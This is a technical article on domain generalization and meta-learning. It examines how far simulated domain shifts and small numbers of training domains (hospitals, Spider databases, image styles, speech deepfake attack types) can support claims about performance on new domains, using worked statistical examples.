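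Knowing that the two divergences are equal is of little use when they are large. A rule that checks the schema for a table called "singer" always separates the concert database from the farm database. If $\mathcal{H}$ includes such rules, the divergence between almost any two databases is 1, the maximum. The simulated and real divergences are then equal whether or not the parser has learned anything useful for a new database.

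Divergence also has no direction. Suppose a model has two weights, and each domain's loss is half the squared distance from that domain's best weights. The best weights are $(1,2)$ for the virtual source, $(1,-2)$ for the virtual target and $(-3,2)$ for the deployment domain. Both targets are at distance 4 from the source. In the simulation, the second weight is the unreliable one, so it looks sensible to shrink it to zero:

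| Weights | Loss on the virtual target | Loss at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,2)$ | 8 | 8 |
| $(1,0)$ | 2 | 10 |

Shrinking the second weight cuts the virtual target loss by three quarters but worsens performance in deployment. Although the simulated shift is exactly the right size, training on it changes the wrong weight.

### What is given up relative to i.i.d.

Under a meta-distribution $\mu$, the "identically distributed" part of the i.i.d. assumption still holds for training and deployment examples taken one at a time. Let $\bar P$ be the average of all the domain distributions, weighted by $\mu$. An example from a training domain chosen uniformly at random has distribution $\bar P$, averaged over the draw of the domains, and so does an example from a newly drawn deployment domain.

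The equal weighting matters because, if large hospitals treat sicker patients, a patient picked at random from the pooled data would on average be sicker than a patient in a randomly chosen new hospital.

(The 2011 paper calls its training examples "neither independent nor identically distributed", which may look like a contradiction. In that paper each example comes with an estimate of the distribution of inputs in its domain. The quality of the estimate depends on the number of examples in the domain, so these enlarged examples need not share a distribution even when the original ones do.)

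What no longer holds is independence between examples from the same domain. Two questions about the farm database share its tables and vocabulary, so if the parser gets one of them wrong, it is more likely to get the other wrong too. Suppose the correlation between errors on two questions about the same database is $r$, and every database has $m$ questions. An error rate measured on $N$ questions is then only as precise as one measured on

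$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent questions. Spider's 8,659 training questions come to about 59 per database. If $r$ were 0.1, an error rate measured on that many questions, with a fixed parser that hadn't trained on them, would be as precise as one from about 1,270 independent questions. The value 0.1 is only an illustration, but even a modest correlation has a large effect when there are many questions per domain.

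The independent units are now domains instead of examples. Blanchard and colleagues bound the gap between the average training loss and the expected loss on a new domain, and for a loss between 0 and 1, one term of the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2K}},$$

where $K$ is the number of training domains and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence and with 146 domains, it is 0.10. If the 8,659 questions were independent, one could put 8,659 in place of $K$, and the term would be 0.013. More questions about the same databases don't reduce it at all.

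Lee and colleagues' method for constructing prediction intervals depends on the number of groups in the same way. It sets some groups aside for calibration and gives each the same total weight, however many examples it has. Under their assumption of two-level exchangeability, the interval for an example from a new group covers the true answer with at least the chosen probability. For 90% coverage, a finite interval requires at least nine calibration groups. With eight calibration classrooms, the interval can be infinitely wide even if each has a thousand children.

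Chao, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning as Supervised Learning*, apply the i.i.d. assumption to whole tasks, which they treat as independent draws from a distribution over tasks. Each task is a single labelled example, with a source dataset as the input and the model that would work best on the target as the label. A method learned from one set of tasks may then fail on another for the same reasons that supervised learning fails, such as too few examples or a change in their distribution. They also point out that Baxter and Andreas Maurer, in earlier theory, analysed models applied to data from the same distribution as their training set, so that theory doesn't cover domain generalization.

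The virtual tasks in MLDG and DG-MAML don't satisfy this assumption, because they reuse the same domains. For example, holding out each of four hospitals in turn gives four tasks, but every task involves all four hospitals. Similarly, Spider's 146 databases can be split in a huge number of ways, but they are still only 146 draws.

Expected error is also less useful to an individual user under a meta-distribution. Under the i.i.d. assumption, it is roughly the error a user will experience over many predictions, but under a meta-distribution it is an average over domains, and a user usually has only one. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a classifier with an average error of 0.25 that makes no mistakes on three quarters of the domains and is always wrong on the rest. A hospital in the last quarter would get only wrong predictions.

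Guarding against every conceivable domain is impossible without restrictions on how domains can differ. Dwork and colleagues ask for an error below a fixed threshold on nearly every domain. Eastwood and colleagues choose a probability $\alpha$ and minimize the loss level that a model stays below with that probability across domains, so $\alpha=1$ corresponds to the worst case and $\alpha=0.5$ to the median domain. MLDG averages the loss over its virtual targets, so it aims for good average performance even when its simulated shifts are perfectly representative.

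### When i.i.d. holds and representative shift fails

An assumption is logically weaker than another if it holds whenever the other does. Representative shift would be weaker than i.i.d. in this sense if i.i.d. meant that all domains had the same distribution, because the meta-distribution would then have only one possible outcome and neither the simulation nor deployment would have any shift.

Examples can be i.i.d. even if the domains are very different, because the assumption requires only that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution, which can be a mixture. Suppose a company uses a parser only on the 146 databases from its training set, and the training questions and users' questions are random draws from the same mixture of databases. The i.i.d. assumption then holds exactly. But if the company trains the parser with DG-MAML, each virtual task simulates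 a move to databases with different tables and vocabulary. That move never happens in deployment, so the representative-shift assumption is false.

With the farm database, the i.i.d. assumption fails, but representative shift may hold. So neither assumption implies the other. Wang and colleagues are right in a looser sense, since representative shift allows for unseen databases and i.i.d. sampling from a fixed set of databases does not. But a developer can't adopt representative shift as the safe choice on the grounds that it assumes less, and it is the wrong assumption for a parser that will only ever see familiar databases.

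Statisticians treat the two situations as separate problems. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) distinguishes predicting an observation on a new subject from predicting a new observation on an existing one. Lee and colleagues study only new groups, and call prediction for a group already in the data "a fundamentally different inference problem". *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) also allows for cases in between, where some observations from the test group are already available, such as a new hospital that has labelled a few scans.

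Wang and colleagues tested DG-MAML under conditions close to the company example, using the split in which every test database also appears in training. They expected it might do worse than ordinary training, because it optimizes for unseen databases, but it raised the basic parser's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. This gain is about 22 of the 1,991 test questions, so chance may account for some of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method captures a more general kind of robustness. If they are right, better results on unseen databases don't by themselves show that the simulated shifts were representative, because some of the improvement might have appeared without any shift.

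### How hard are the virtual tasks?

Even with exchangeable domains, a virtual task usually differs from deployment in one respect, which is that it has fewer source domains. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the average length of stay in hospital $i$ is $m_i$ days. The $m_i$ are independent draws with variance $\tau^2$, and each hospital has enough patients to measure its own average exactly. To predict the average for a new hospital, one takes the mean $\bar m$ of $n$ source hospitals. The new hospital's average varies with variance $\tau^2$, the mean of the sources varies with variance $\tau^2/n$, and the two are independent. The expected squared error is therefore

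$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m_{\text{new}}-\bar m)^2\big]=\tau^2+\frac{\tau^2}{n}=\tau^2\left(1+\frac1n\right).$$

With four training hospitals, all four are sources at deployment, but a virtual task must hold out at least one. In the last column of the table, $\tau$ is two days.

| Prediction for | Hospitals averaged | Expected squared error | In days² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four training hospitals | 4 | $0.75\,\tau^2$ | 3.0 |
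| A new hospital at deployment | 4 | $1.25\,\tau^2$ | 5.0 |
| A virtual target | 3 | $1.33\,\tau^2$ | 5.3 |
| A virtual target | 2 | $1.5\,\tau^2$ | 6.0 |

Virtual tasks with three sources overstate the deployment error by about 7%, and those with two sources overstate it by 20%. All the hospitals come from the same distribution, so the number of sources causes the overstatement. The relative differences would be smaller when predicting an individual patient's stay, because the variance between patients within a hospital would add the same amount to every row.

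Whether the simulated shift seems too small or too large also depends on how it is measured. With two sources and two targets, the expected squared gap between the average of the sources and the average of the targets is only $\tau^2$, because averaging two targets cancels some of their variation. This is less than the $1.25\,\tau^2$ at deployment, so a researcher who compared pooled groups would conclude that the simulated shift was too small. But the error on each target is $1.5\,\tau^2$, so a researcher who looked at each hospital separately would conclude that the shift was too large.

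The first row shows why validation on familiar domains is misleading. The error is small because each training hospital is included in the average used to predict it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare two ways of choosing a model's settings without access to the deployment domain. Pooled validation sets aside some examples from every training domain and pools them, which assumes that training and test examples have similar distributions. Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes a meta-distribution. In the hospital model, pooled validation gives $0.75\,\tau^2$, which is 40% too low for a new hospital, while leave-one-domain-out validation gives $1.33\,\tau^2$. For a prediction about the same four hospitals, pooled validation is exactly right and the leave-one-domain-out figure is 78% too high.

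Overstating the error by 7% is harmless if it affects all the candidate models equally, but it can lead to the wrong choice if one model is better with three sources and another with four. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz retrain the chosen model on all the training domains, so the final model is trained on one more domain than the models used to choose its settings. In the hospital model, the overstatement from leaving one domain out is $1/(K^2-1)$, which is negligible for 146 databases.

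More sources can't remove $\tau^2$, the variation of the new hospital around the overall mean. Blanchard and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even with the best possible predictor, the expected loss on a new domain is at least the average of the lowest losses achievable in each domain separately. Here the prediction would have no error if we knew the new hospital's average, but would still be off by about two days if we knew only the averages of all the other hospitals.

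The model also shows why independence between the training and deployment domains isn't enough to justify splitting. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) derives bounds that require the test domains to be independent of the training domains but allow the training domains to be correlated with each other. Suppose the four training hospitals belong to one chain, and the chain's policies account for half of the variance $\tau^2$. The effect of these policies cancels when hospitals in the chain are used to predict another in the same chain, so the virtual tasks with three sources have an expected error of $0.67\,\tau^2$. For an unrelated hospital, the expected error is $1.63\,\tau^2$, more than twice as large. If the new hospital belonged to the same chain, all five would be exchangeable again, and its expected error would be $0.63\,\tau^2$, close to that of the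 virtual tasks.

Training on virtual tasks may not help even when the tasks are representative. For example, if each hospital's loss is the squared distance between the prediction and $m_i$, MLDG with symmetric splits gives the same answer as pooled training in this one-parameter problem.

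## What a small number of training domains can establish

A handful of training domains provides rather little evidence about a new domain, even if the new domain is exchangeable with them or drawn independently from the same meta-distribution. The standard image benchmarks for domain generalization have about four to six domains, and a medical study may have data from only three or four hospitals.

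### Many splits, few domains

Each of $K$ training domains can go into the virtual source group or the virtual target group, which gives $2^K$ assignments. Two of these leave a group empty, so there are $2^K-2$ usable splits. Three domains allow 6 splits, six allow 62, and ten allow 1,022.

The hospital model shows exactly why extra splits can't replace extra domains. There, the average of $n$ source hospitals' lengths of stay serves as the prediction for a hospital left out. Let $s^2$ be the sample variance of the $K$ hospital averages. If we take every possible choice of $n$ sources and one left-out hospital, the mean squared error is always

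$$s^2\left(1+\frac1n\right).$$

If three hospitals have averages of 0, 1 and 5 days, the sample variance is $s^2=7$. Predicting each average from the mean of the other two gives squared errors of 9, 2.25 and 20.25. Their mean is 10.5, which is $7\times1.5$, so averaging the error over all the splits adds no information beyond $s^2$.

The estimate $s^2$ of the true variance between hospitals becomes more precise as $K$ increases. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true variance with four hospitals runs from about a third to 14 times $s^2$. With 146 hospitals, it runs from 0.80 to 1.28 times $s^2$.

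Resplitting is still worth doing, because the result of a single split depends on which hospital was left out. However, Khoee and colleagues point out that meta-learning often requires a large number of tasks, and that the tasks have to be diverse enough. Resplitting increases the number of tasks, but their diversity has to come from the domains.

### Testing a finished model on new domains

The easiest case to analyse is a finished model tested on $M$ further domains that played no part in training it or choosing its settings. If the $M$ test domains and the deployment domain are exchangeable, each of the $M+1$ is equally likely to have the highest error. The probability that the deployment domain has a higher error than every test domain is therefore at most $1/(M+1)$, which is 25% for three test domains and 5% for 19. Ties can make the probability lower.

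The calculation requires no knowledge of how errors vary between domains, but it doesn't show how much worse the new domain might be. The 5% is an average over repeated draws of all 20 domains, so someone who happened to draw 19 easy test domains faces a higher risk and can't tell.

With independent draws, we can also put an upper bound on the share of bad domains in the population, where a domain is bad if the model's error on it exceeds some threshold. If that share is $p$, the probability that $M$ random domains all turn out well is $(1-p)^M$. When a tenth of domains are bad, this probability is 5.2% for 28 domains and 4.7% for 29, so it takes 29 successes in a row to rule out, at 95% confidence, that a tenth or more of domains are bad. After three successes, the share could still be as high as 63% at the same confidence, because $0.37^3$ is about 0.05.

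| Test domains, all successful | Chance that a new domain is worse than all of them | Largest share of bad domains not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 6 | 14% | 39% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 29 | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 7.2% |

The number of domains in the last row matches the number of databases in Spider's private test set. Allowing one failure raises the number of test domains needed to rule out a bad share of a tenth from 29 to 46.

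The last column assumes independence, so it doesn't apply to a region whose hospitals all share one brand of scanner. It also assumes that each test domain has enough examples to show whether the model does well on it. With only 20 labelled examples in a domain, a true error rate of 30% can easily be measured as 20% or 40%.

The calculation is also invalid if the developer uses the test domains to choose the model. Suppose a developer tries 20 models and keeps one that succeeded on every test domain. If each of the 20 fails on a tenth of domains, the chance that at least one passes on all $M$ test domains could be as high as $20\times0.9^M$. To bring this below 5%, the developer needs 57 test domains.

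### Domains and examples per domain

Training uses the training domains to select from far more than 20 models. Theorists therefore look for bounds that hold for every model in a class at once, including whichever one training selects.

Blanchard and colleagues prove such a bound for average loss. Let each of the $K$ training domains supply $n$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the average training loss and the expected loss on a new domain is at most

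$$C_1\left(\frac{\log K+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{h/2}+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt K}+C_3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}}$$

for every classifier in the class. The constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ depend on the class and the loss, and $h$, which lies between 0 and 1, depends on how smoothly the classifier responds to a change in the domain. A hospital study with thousands of scans per hospital can make the first term small, but only more hospitals can reduce the other two. To prove that their method approaches the best possible predictor, Blanchard and colleagues need both $K$ and $n$ to grow without limit. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) also derives bounds that become tight only when both numbers grow.

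The first term arises because their classifier takes an estimate of the domain's input distribution as an input, which an ordinary parser does not. One example per database would be enough to measure a parser's average loss if there were enough databases. With a fixed number of labels, it is usually better to spread them across more domains. Suppose errors within a hospital have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier illustration for Spider. Then 600 labels from six hospitals measure a fixed model's error rate as precisely as 55 independent labels would, while 600 labels from 60 hospitals measure it as precisely as about 316 would.

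### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork and colleagues ask how many domains a learner must train on to have an error of at most some threshold $t$ on nearly every new domain. They assume that at least one classifier in the class has an error somewhat below $t$ on every domain, and they make no other assumption about how the domains are related.

What a small number of training domains can establish depends on how freely performance can vary from one domain to another. For example, with an error threshold of 30% and a margin of 10 points, a classifier does well at a hospital if its error is below 20% and badly if its error is above 30%. Suppose there are two hospitals, and the class contains a classifier that does well at both, one that does badly at both, one that does well at the first and badly at the second, and one that does the reverse. If we know only that a classifier from this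 class does well at one hospital, we can't infer how it does at the other.

In general, a class $\mathcal{H}$ shatters a set of domains $S$ at threshold $t$ with margin $\eta$ if, for every subset $E$ of $S$, some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ has

- an error below $t-\eta$ on every domain in $E$, and
- an error above $t$ on every domain in $S$ outside $E$.

The domain shattering dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set of domains that $\mathcal{H}$ shatters. Shattering $d$ domains requires a different classifier for each of their $2^d$ subsets, so a class of 20 classifiers has a dimension of at most 4.

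Dwork and colleagues analyse a min-max learner, which picks the classifier with the lowest error on its worst training domain. They show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains on which its error exceeds $t$ is at most of order

$$\frac{d\log^2K+\log(1/\delta)}{K}.$$

The proof has two steps. First, some classifier does well on every domain, so the one with the best worst case must also do well on every training domain (the margin allows for measurement error). The second step shows that no classifier in the class is likely to do well on all $K$ training domains while failing on many others. For one fixed classifier, the success-run calculation gives this probability. For a whole class, Dwork and colleagues multiply the probability by the number of patterns of success and failure that the class can produce on $2K$ domains, which is limited when $d$ is small.

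The two parts of the formula match these steps. At 95% confidence, $\log(1/\delta)/K$ is about $3/K$, close to the exact success-run figure for a fixed model. The term with $d$ is the amount added for choosing the model on the same domains. The formula has an unspecified constant, so it gives no exact number for a particular study. But even if the constant and $d$ were both 1, the bound for six domains would be 1.03, which rules nothing out because a share can't be larger than 1. For 146 domains it would be 0.19.

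They also prove that no learner can do much better. The hard case has one very common domain, on which every classifier is perfect, and $d$ rare ones. Each rare domain comes in one of two versions, and no classifier does well on both. A learner that has seen few domains has missed most of the rare ones, so it can only guess their versions. The resulting lower bound is of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/K$, which matches the upper bound except for the factor $\log^2K$. The bounds also differ in that the lower one applies to a stricter error threshold than $t$ and requires adding a few artificial domains to the family. Without them, the bound could fail. For instance, if the inputs in different domains never overlap, a learner that knows the whole family can combine the best answers for every domain without seeing any training data.

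The dimension $d$ can be much smaller than the number of domains in the family. Suppose every hospital closely resembles one of five types, meaning that any reasonably good classifier has nearly the same error at a hospital as on its type. Then $d$ is at most 5, even with thousands of hospitals.

$d$ is also related to the VC dimension $v$, the standard measure of the complexity of a class of classifiers. $v$ is the largest number of examples that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. Dwork and colleagues prove that $d$ is at most of order $v\log(1/\eta)$, and that some families reach this limit. So if finitely many examples are enough to learn a class on a single domain, finitely many domains are enough to learn a classifier that handles nearly all domains, provided that the class contains one that does well on all of them.

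This result is reassuring in principle but offers little help with a neural network. The VC dimension of a network with 10 million parameters is typically in the millions or higher, so the limit on $d$ is too high to be useful for a study with 146 domains. The true $d$ could be far smaller, but Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally difficult to compute.

### Low average error or low error almost everywhere

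The two goals can conflict. Dwork and colleagues compare a classifier with an error of 0.3 on every domain with one that makes no errors on half of the domains and has an error of 0.5 on the rest. Pooled training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25, even though an error of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin when there are two equally common labels. The min-max learner selects the first, as long as the training data include at least one domain of each kind.

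When the average error across domains is very low, only a small share of them can have a high error. If the average is $e$, at most a share $e/t$ of the domains can have an error of $t$ or more. An average of 0.01 therefore means that at most 3.3% of domains have an error of 0.3 or more. With an average of 0.25, the limit is 83%, which guarantees little.

A good average over domains is of little use to a single hospital, but it is useful to a company that serves thousands of databases and cares about its total number of wrong queries. The min-max rule also has a practical weakness, because a single training hospital with many wrong labels can determine which classifier it picks.

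### Leave-one-domain-out validation

MLDG splits the training domains to calculate training steps. Leave-one-domain-out validation uses the same kind of split to estimate how well a model will do on a new domain, or to choose settings such as the learning rate. The score for each choice of settings is the average accuracy of $K$ models, each tested on the domain it didn't train on.

Leaving out each of Spider's 146 training databases in turn would take 1,460 hours, about two months, for a single choice of settings, because each run of Wang and colleagues' basic parser takes 10 hours. Leaving out a tenth of the databases at a time would reduce this to ten runs, but each model would then train on about 131 databases instead of 145.

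In the hospital model, training on one fewer domain overstates the error by 12.5% with three domains and 2.9% with six. The overstatement could be larger for a network that learns to ignore an unreliable feature only after seeing it fail in several domains. PACS has four styles, and researchers hide one for the final test. Leave-one-domain-out validation then trains each model on two of the remaining three.

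Choosing the best score biases the estimate upward. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz try 20 random settings for each algorithm. If all 20 were equally good and each score had independent random noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest score would on average be about 1.9 points too high. They avoid reporting this inflated score by testing the chosen model on a domain that played no part in the choice.

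With few domains, the average itself is also uncertain. On PACS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's pooled model scored 88.1% on art paintings, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photos and 79.1% on sketches, each time after training on the other three styles. If we treat the four styles as a random sample, the standard error of the average is about 4.6 points. Published tables give much smaller ± figures. Eastwood and colleagues, for example, list pooled training on PACS at 85.5% ± 0.2. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz calculate their error bars by repeating the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, but always with the same four styles. Error bars of this kind measure how much the result would vary between runs on PACS and don't include how much it would vary with other styles.

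Comparing two methods on the same styles removes much of this variation, but not all of it. Against the best earlier result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list for PACS, their pooled model gained 5.1 points on art, 1.0 on photos and 0.5 on sketches, and lost 1.4 on cartoons. The average gain is 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.4. So even a method that is ahead on three of the four styles might have no advantage on image styles in general. (These standard errors are only rough, because the four training sets overlap and nobody picked the styles at random.)

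### Aiming for a chosen share of domains

Eastwood and colleagues seek a low loss level that the model stays below on a chosen share $\alpha$ of domains, an approach they call quantile risk minimization. This goal lies between optimizing for the average and optimizing for the worst case.

The EQRM algorithm first computes the model's average loss on each training domain. It then fits a smooth distribution to these $K$ losses to estimate how loss varies across all domains, and adjusts the model to lower the $\alpha$-quantile of that distribution. Without the smoothing, the estimate would rule out any new domain being worse than the worst training domain, but the smooth distribution has a tail that extends past the largest training loss.

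With few domains, though, this tail comes from the smoothing rule, not the data. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that different rules build in different assumptions about how heavy it is. The rank calculation shows that without such an assumption, three domains aren't enough to locate any quantile above 75%, even for a fixed model, because a new domain can be worse than all three a quarter of the time. With 243 domains, the limit is 99.6%.

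The estimated quantile also provably approaches the true one as the number of domains and the number of examples per domain grow. More examples per domain reduce the error in the estimated loss level, while more domains reduce the error in the probability that a domain's loss stays within that level. With few training domains, a developer who asks for 90% may get a model whose loss stays within the estimated level on only 70% of domains.

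Their largest test with real photographs is iWildCam, in which a model identifies 182 animal species in pictures from automatic cameras. Each camera is a domain, with 243 for training and 48 for testing. The table shows the loss on the test cameras.

| Training | Average | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.31 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.90$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
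| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

Each of these two EQRM models has the lowest loss at the quantile it was trained for. But Eastwood and colleagues trained three others, with $\alpha$ at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and each had a higher loss at its own quantile than a model trained with a higher $\alpha$. So $\alpha$ seems to work better as a rough control for caution than as a precise probability. The results at the 99% quantile depend on only one or two of the 48 cameras. EQRM's lower average loss is surprising, because pooled training is the method designed to minimize average loss. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the small number of test cameras may be unrepresentative, or that the test cameras aren't drawn from the same distribution, because this benchmark's test domains tend to be harder.

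On a dataset of molecules with 44,930 training domains, the results are closer to what the theory predicts. Pooled training had the lowest average loss, 0.051 against 0.053 for EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$, but its loss on the worst test domain was 16.04, against 7.16 for EQRM. The domains have only 3.6 examples on average, so some of the extreme losses may reflect a few unusual molecules.

EQRM can also help with just two training domains, although $\alpha$ then has no real meaning as a probability. Eastwood and colleagues test this on coloured digits, where colour predicts the label well in both training domains but mostly points to the wrong label in the test domain. Pooled training scored 27.9%, while EQRM scored 71.4% after some initial pooled training. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, EQRM favours models whose loss is the same in both training domains, which rules against models that rely on colour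 because their loss differs between the two. The improvement depends on the assumption that a feature which works equally well in both training domains will also work in the test domain, and two domains are far too few to establish that statistically.

### Who draws the domains, and who chooses the caution

Eastwood and colleagues concede that independent domains are "rarely true in practice", since hospitals share funders and service providers. They propose that a developer choose 100 US hospitals at random, train on their data with the desired $\alpha$, and deploy the model to all US hospitals, where it should succeed with a probability of about $\alpha$. Random selection would make the independence assumption true by design for existing hospitals, though not for ones that open later. The developer could add a test to this proposal by keeping 29 of the 100 hospitals out of training. If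 the finished model did well at all 29, the success-run calculation would support the claim that it works at more than 90% of hospitals, without relying on the theory of EQRM.

Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, argue that the developer shouldn't choose $\alpha$. In their example, an engineer trains a model on data from hospitals across Europe without knowing whether doctors will use it inside or outside Europe. A doctor who does know can better judge how cautious the model should be. The paper proposes training for a range of attitudes to risk at once, so that the doctor can set the level of caution at deployment. This seems sensible if the doctor knows something about the new hospital that the engineer doesn't, but it doesn't give either of them more evidence about how the model behaves in rare domains.

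Their other objection, for which they cite the philosopher and statistician Peter Walley, is that assuming a meta-distribution is equivalent to making the i.i.d. assumption. If we use probabilities to decide how to bet, a distribution over distributions leads to the same bets on a single example as its average does. This equivalence holds for one example, but not for several examples from the same hospital, where an error on the first makes an error on the next more likely.

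Singh and colleagues also claim that more data can't reduce uncertainty about where a model will be used. They are right that adding European hospitals doesn't help the engineer find out whether the model will be used in Asia. But if the new hospital is a random draw from the same population as the training hospitals, adding training hospitals does reduce uncertainty about how the model will perform there.

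### Prediction sets for a new group

Another way to cope with few domains is to report the uncertainty of each prediction. Conformal prediction does this by giving a set or range of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Lee and colleagues require nine calibration groups for 90% coverage. This follows from the same rank calculation, because a tenth group is worse than all nine others with probability at most 10%.

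When there are few environments, setting some aside for calibration leaves even fewer for training. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) compares this approach with a jackknife, which leaves out one environment at a time so that all contribute to both training and calibration. The jackknife tended to give smaller prediction sets when there were few training environments, while setting environments aside worked better when there were many.

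Most of these guarantees are only averages over groups. A method with 90% coverage could produce prediction sets that contain the true answer every time at four fifths of hospitals and only half the time at the rest. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) notes that most existing methods offer only this kind of guarantee, and that without assumptions about the data, there are fundamental limits to what any method can guarantee for particular cases. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* proves one such limit, that no method can guarantee the chosen coverage in each specific environment, although approximate versions of the guarantee are possible.

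*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* uses a limited amount of information from the test environment to shrink prediction sets, and reports notable reductions for Lee and colleagues' method as well. But with a few labelled scans from the new hospital, the guarantee in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* still holds only on average over groups.

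## Choosing splits: random, by similarity, adversarial or matched to deployment

A developer often can't get more training domains, but can choose which ones serve as sources and which as targets in each virtual task. MLDG and DG-MAML choose at random, which is suitable when the deployment domain is exchangeable with the training domains. A developer who chooses targets by another rule can't rely on exchangeability and needs some other reason to think that the simulated shifts resemble the real one.

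### Two domains that hardly differ

Random splits are usually criticised for wasting training steps, but they can also reinforce an unreliable feature. If the virtual source and virtual target are practically identical, their gradients are almost equal. In the earlier example with two features, both would be $(-1,-2)$. The dot product is 5, and the unreliable feature contributes 4 of it. The alignment term then favours the feature it should discourage, because nothing in this virtual task shows that the feature ever fails.

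The risk that a random split produces little shift depends on how many domains each task uses. Suppose 14 domains form two families, one of six and one of eight, and domains in the same family hardly differ. If each task has one source and one target, 47% of tasks draw both domains from the same family. With three sources and three targets, only 1% of tasks draw all six domains from the same family.

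Larger groups avoid the worst case but weaken the shift. In 79% of the tasks with three sources, the sources include both families, so no target comes from an unfamiliar family. Only about 4% of tasks have three sources from one family and three targets from the other.

If half of all deployments stay within a family, a simulation in which half the tasks do too is accurate, even though those tasks are easy. Favouring distant pairs makes sense when there is reason to expect a distant deployment domain. Speech deepfake detection looks like such a case, because people keep inventing new ways to generate speech.

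### Distant targets in speech deepfake detection

The family sizes above come from *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, by Qin, Lee, Tu and two co-authors. Each domain is an "attack type", a method of producing fake speech. Six of the domains come from the training set of ASVspoof 2019 and eight from that of ASVspoof 5, two public benchmarks for detecting fake speech.

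They first trained a detector on a single attack type and tested it on each of the others. Accuracy often stayed fairly high between attack types from ASVspoof 5, but it fell as low as 40.4% between the two benchmarks. Giving two sets of recordings different domain labels evidently doesn't guarantee much of a shift between them.

Next they trained two detectors with MLDG, both using attacks 7–9 from ASVspoof 5 as virtual sources. The first used attacks 10–12 from the same benchmark as virtual targets, and the second used attacks 4–6 from ASVspoof 2019. On the ASVspoof 2019 development set, the first scored 67.08% and the second 95.04%. Qin and her co-authors conclude that simulated shifts are "critical for meta-learning".

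The test set undermines this conclusion. They call it entirely unseen, but Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *ASVspoof 2019*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, that its training and development sets contain fakes made with the same algorithms. The original speech was also recorded under identical conditions, and only the speakers differ. *Spooftral* (2026) lists the same six attacks, A01 to A06, for both sets. Virtual target data contribute to the real training step, so the second detector had trained directly on three of the six algorithms in the test set, while the first had trained on no fakes from ASVspoof 2019.

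*Spooftral* reports 2,548 genuine clips and 22,296 fakes in the development set, so a detector that always answers "fake" would score 89.7%. If every clip counts equally, the first detector did far worse than that and must have accepted at least a quarter of the fakes as genuine. The second made about half as many errors as always answering "fake" would.

This criticism doesn't apply to the single-attack experiment, which shows that some attack types are much further apart than others. The MLDG experiment shows only that training on ASVspoof 2019 attacks helps on ASVspoof 2019. Pooled training on the same attacks might have done just as well, but the case study doesn't include that comparison. A cleaner test would train both detectors on all nine attack types (4 to 12), pairing the types within benchmarks for one detector and across benchmarks for the other, and test both on a third dataset.

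### When the gradients oppose each other

When targets are distant, the source and target gradients can conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative. This happened in over 43% of training steps in the second MLDG run. *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* argues that simply adding conflicting gradients can weaken progress on one or both losses and make training unstable.

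It's hard to tell how much of the 43% is due to distance. Each gradient comes from a small, noisy batch, and two gradients of pure noise would have a negative dot product about half the time. The case study plots the gradients' similarity only for the distant targets, so there is no rate for nearby targets to compare with the 43%.

The proposed remedy comes after the usual trial step. It leaves the source gradient $F'$ alone and changes the target gradient $G'$ from the trial parameters:

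1. Calculate the dot product $F'\cdot G'$. If it is zero or positive, keep $G'$ as it is.
2. If it is negative, remove the part of $G'$ that points against $F'$:

$$G'_{\text{proj}}=G'-\frac{F'\cdot G'}{\lVert F'\rVert^2}\,F'$$

3. Take the real step from the original parameters along $-(F'+\beta G'_{\text{proj}})$, with $\beta=0.5$.

After step 2 the two gradients are perpendicular, so for a small step the target no longer slows progress on the sources. PCGrad, an older multi-task learning method, adjusts both gradients when they conflict. Qin and her co-authors adjust only one because they regard the source gradient as the main learning signal.

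The two-feature example shows the downside of the projection. In it, $F'=(-1,-2)$ and $G'=(-1,2)$, so the dot product is $-3$ and the projected target gradient is $(-1.6,\,0.8)$. The table gives the changes for $\beta=0.5$ as multiples of the step size, ignoring the small difference between the original and trial parameters.

| Real step | Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Change in source loss | Change in target loss |
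|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without projection | +1.5 | +1.0 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| With projection | +1.8 | +1.6 | −5.0 | +1.4 |

The projected step is better for the sources and worse for the target, and it puts more weight on the unreliable second feature. The same happens for any pair of conflicting gradients, at least for small steps. The projection deletes the part of $G'$ that opposes $F'$, which is also the evidence that something the model is learning from the sources fails elsewhere. But the method usually had lower error than ordinary MLDG in the paper's benchmarks, so the effect of a single step can't fully explain its performance. The projection also deletes some noise, which may help.

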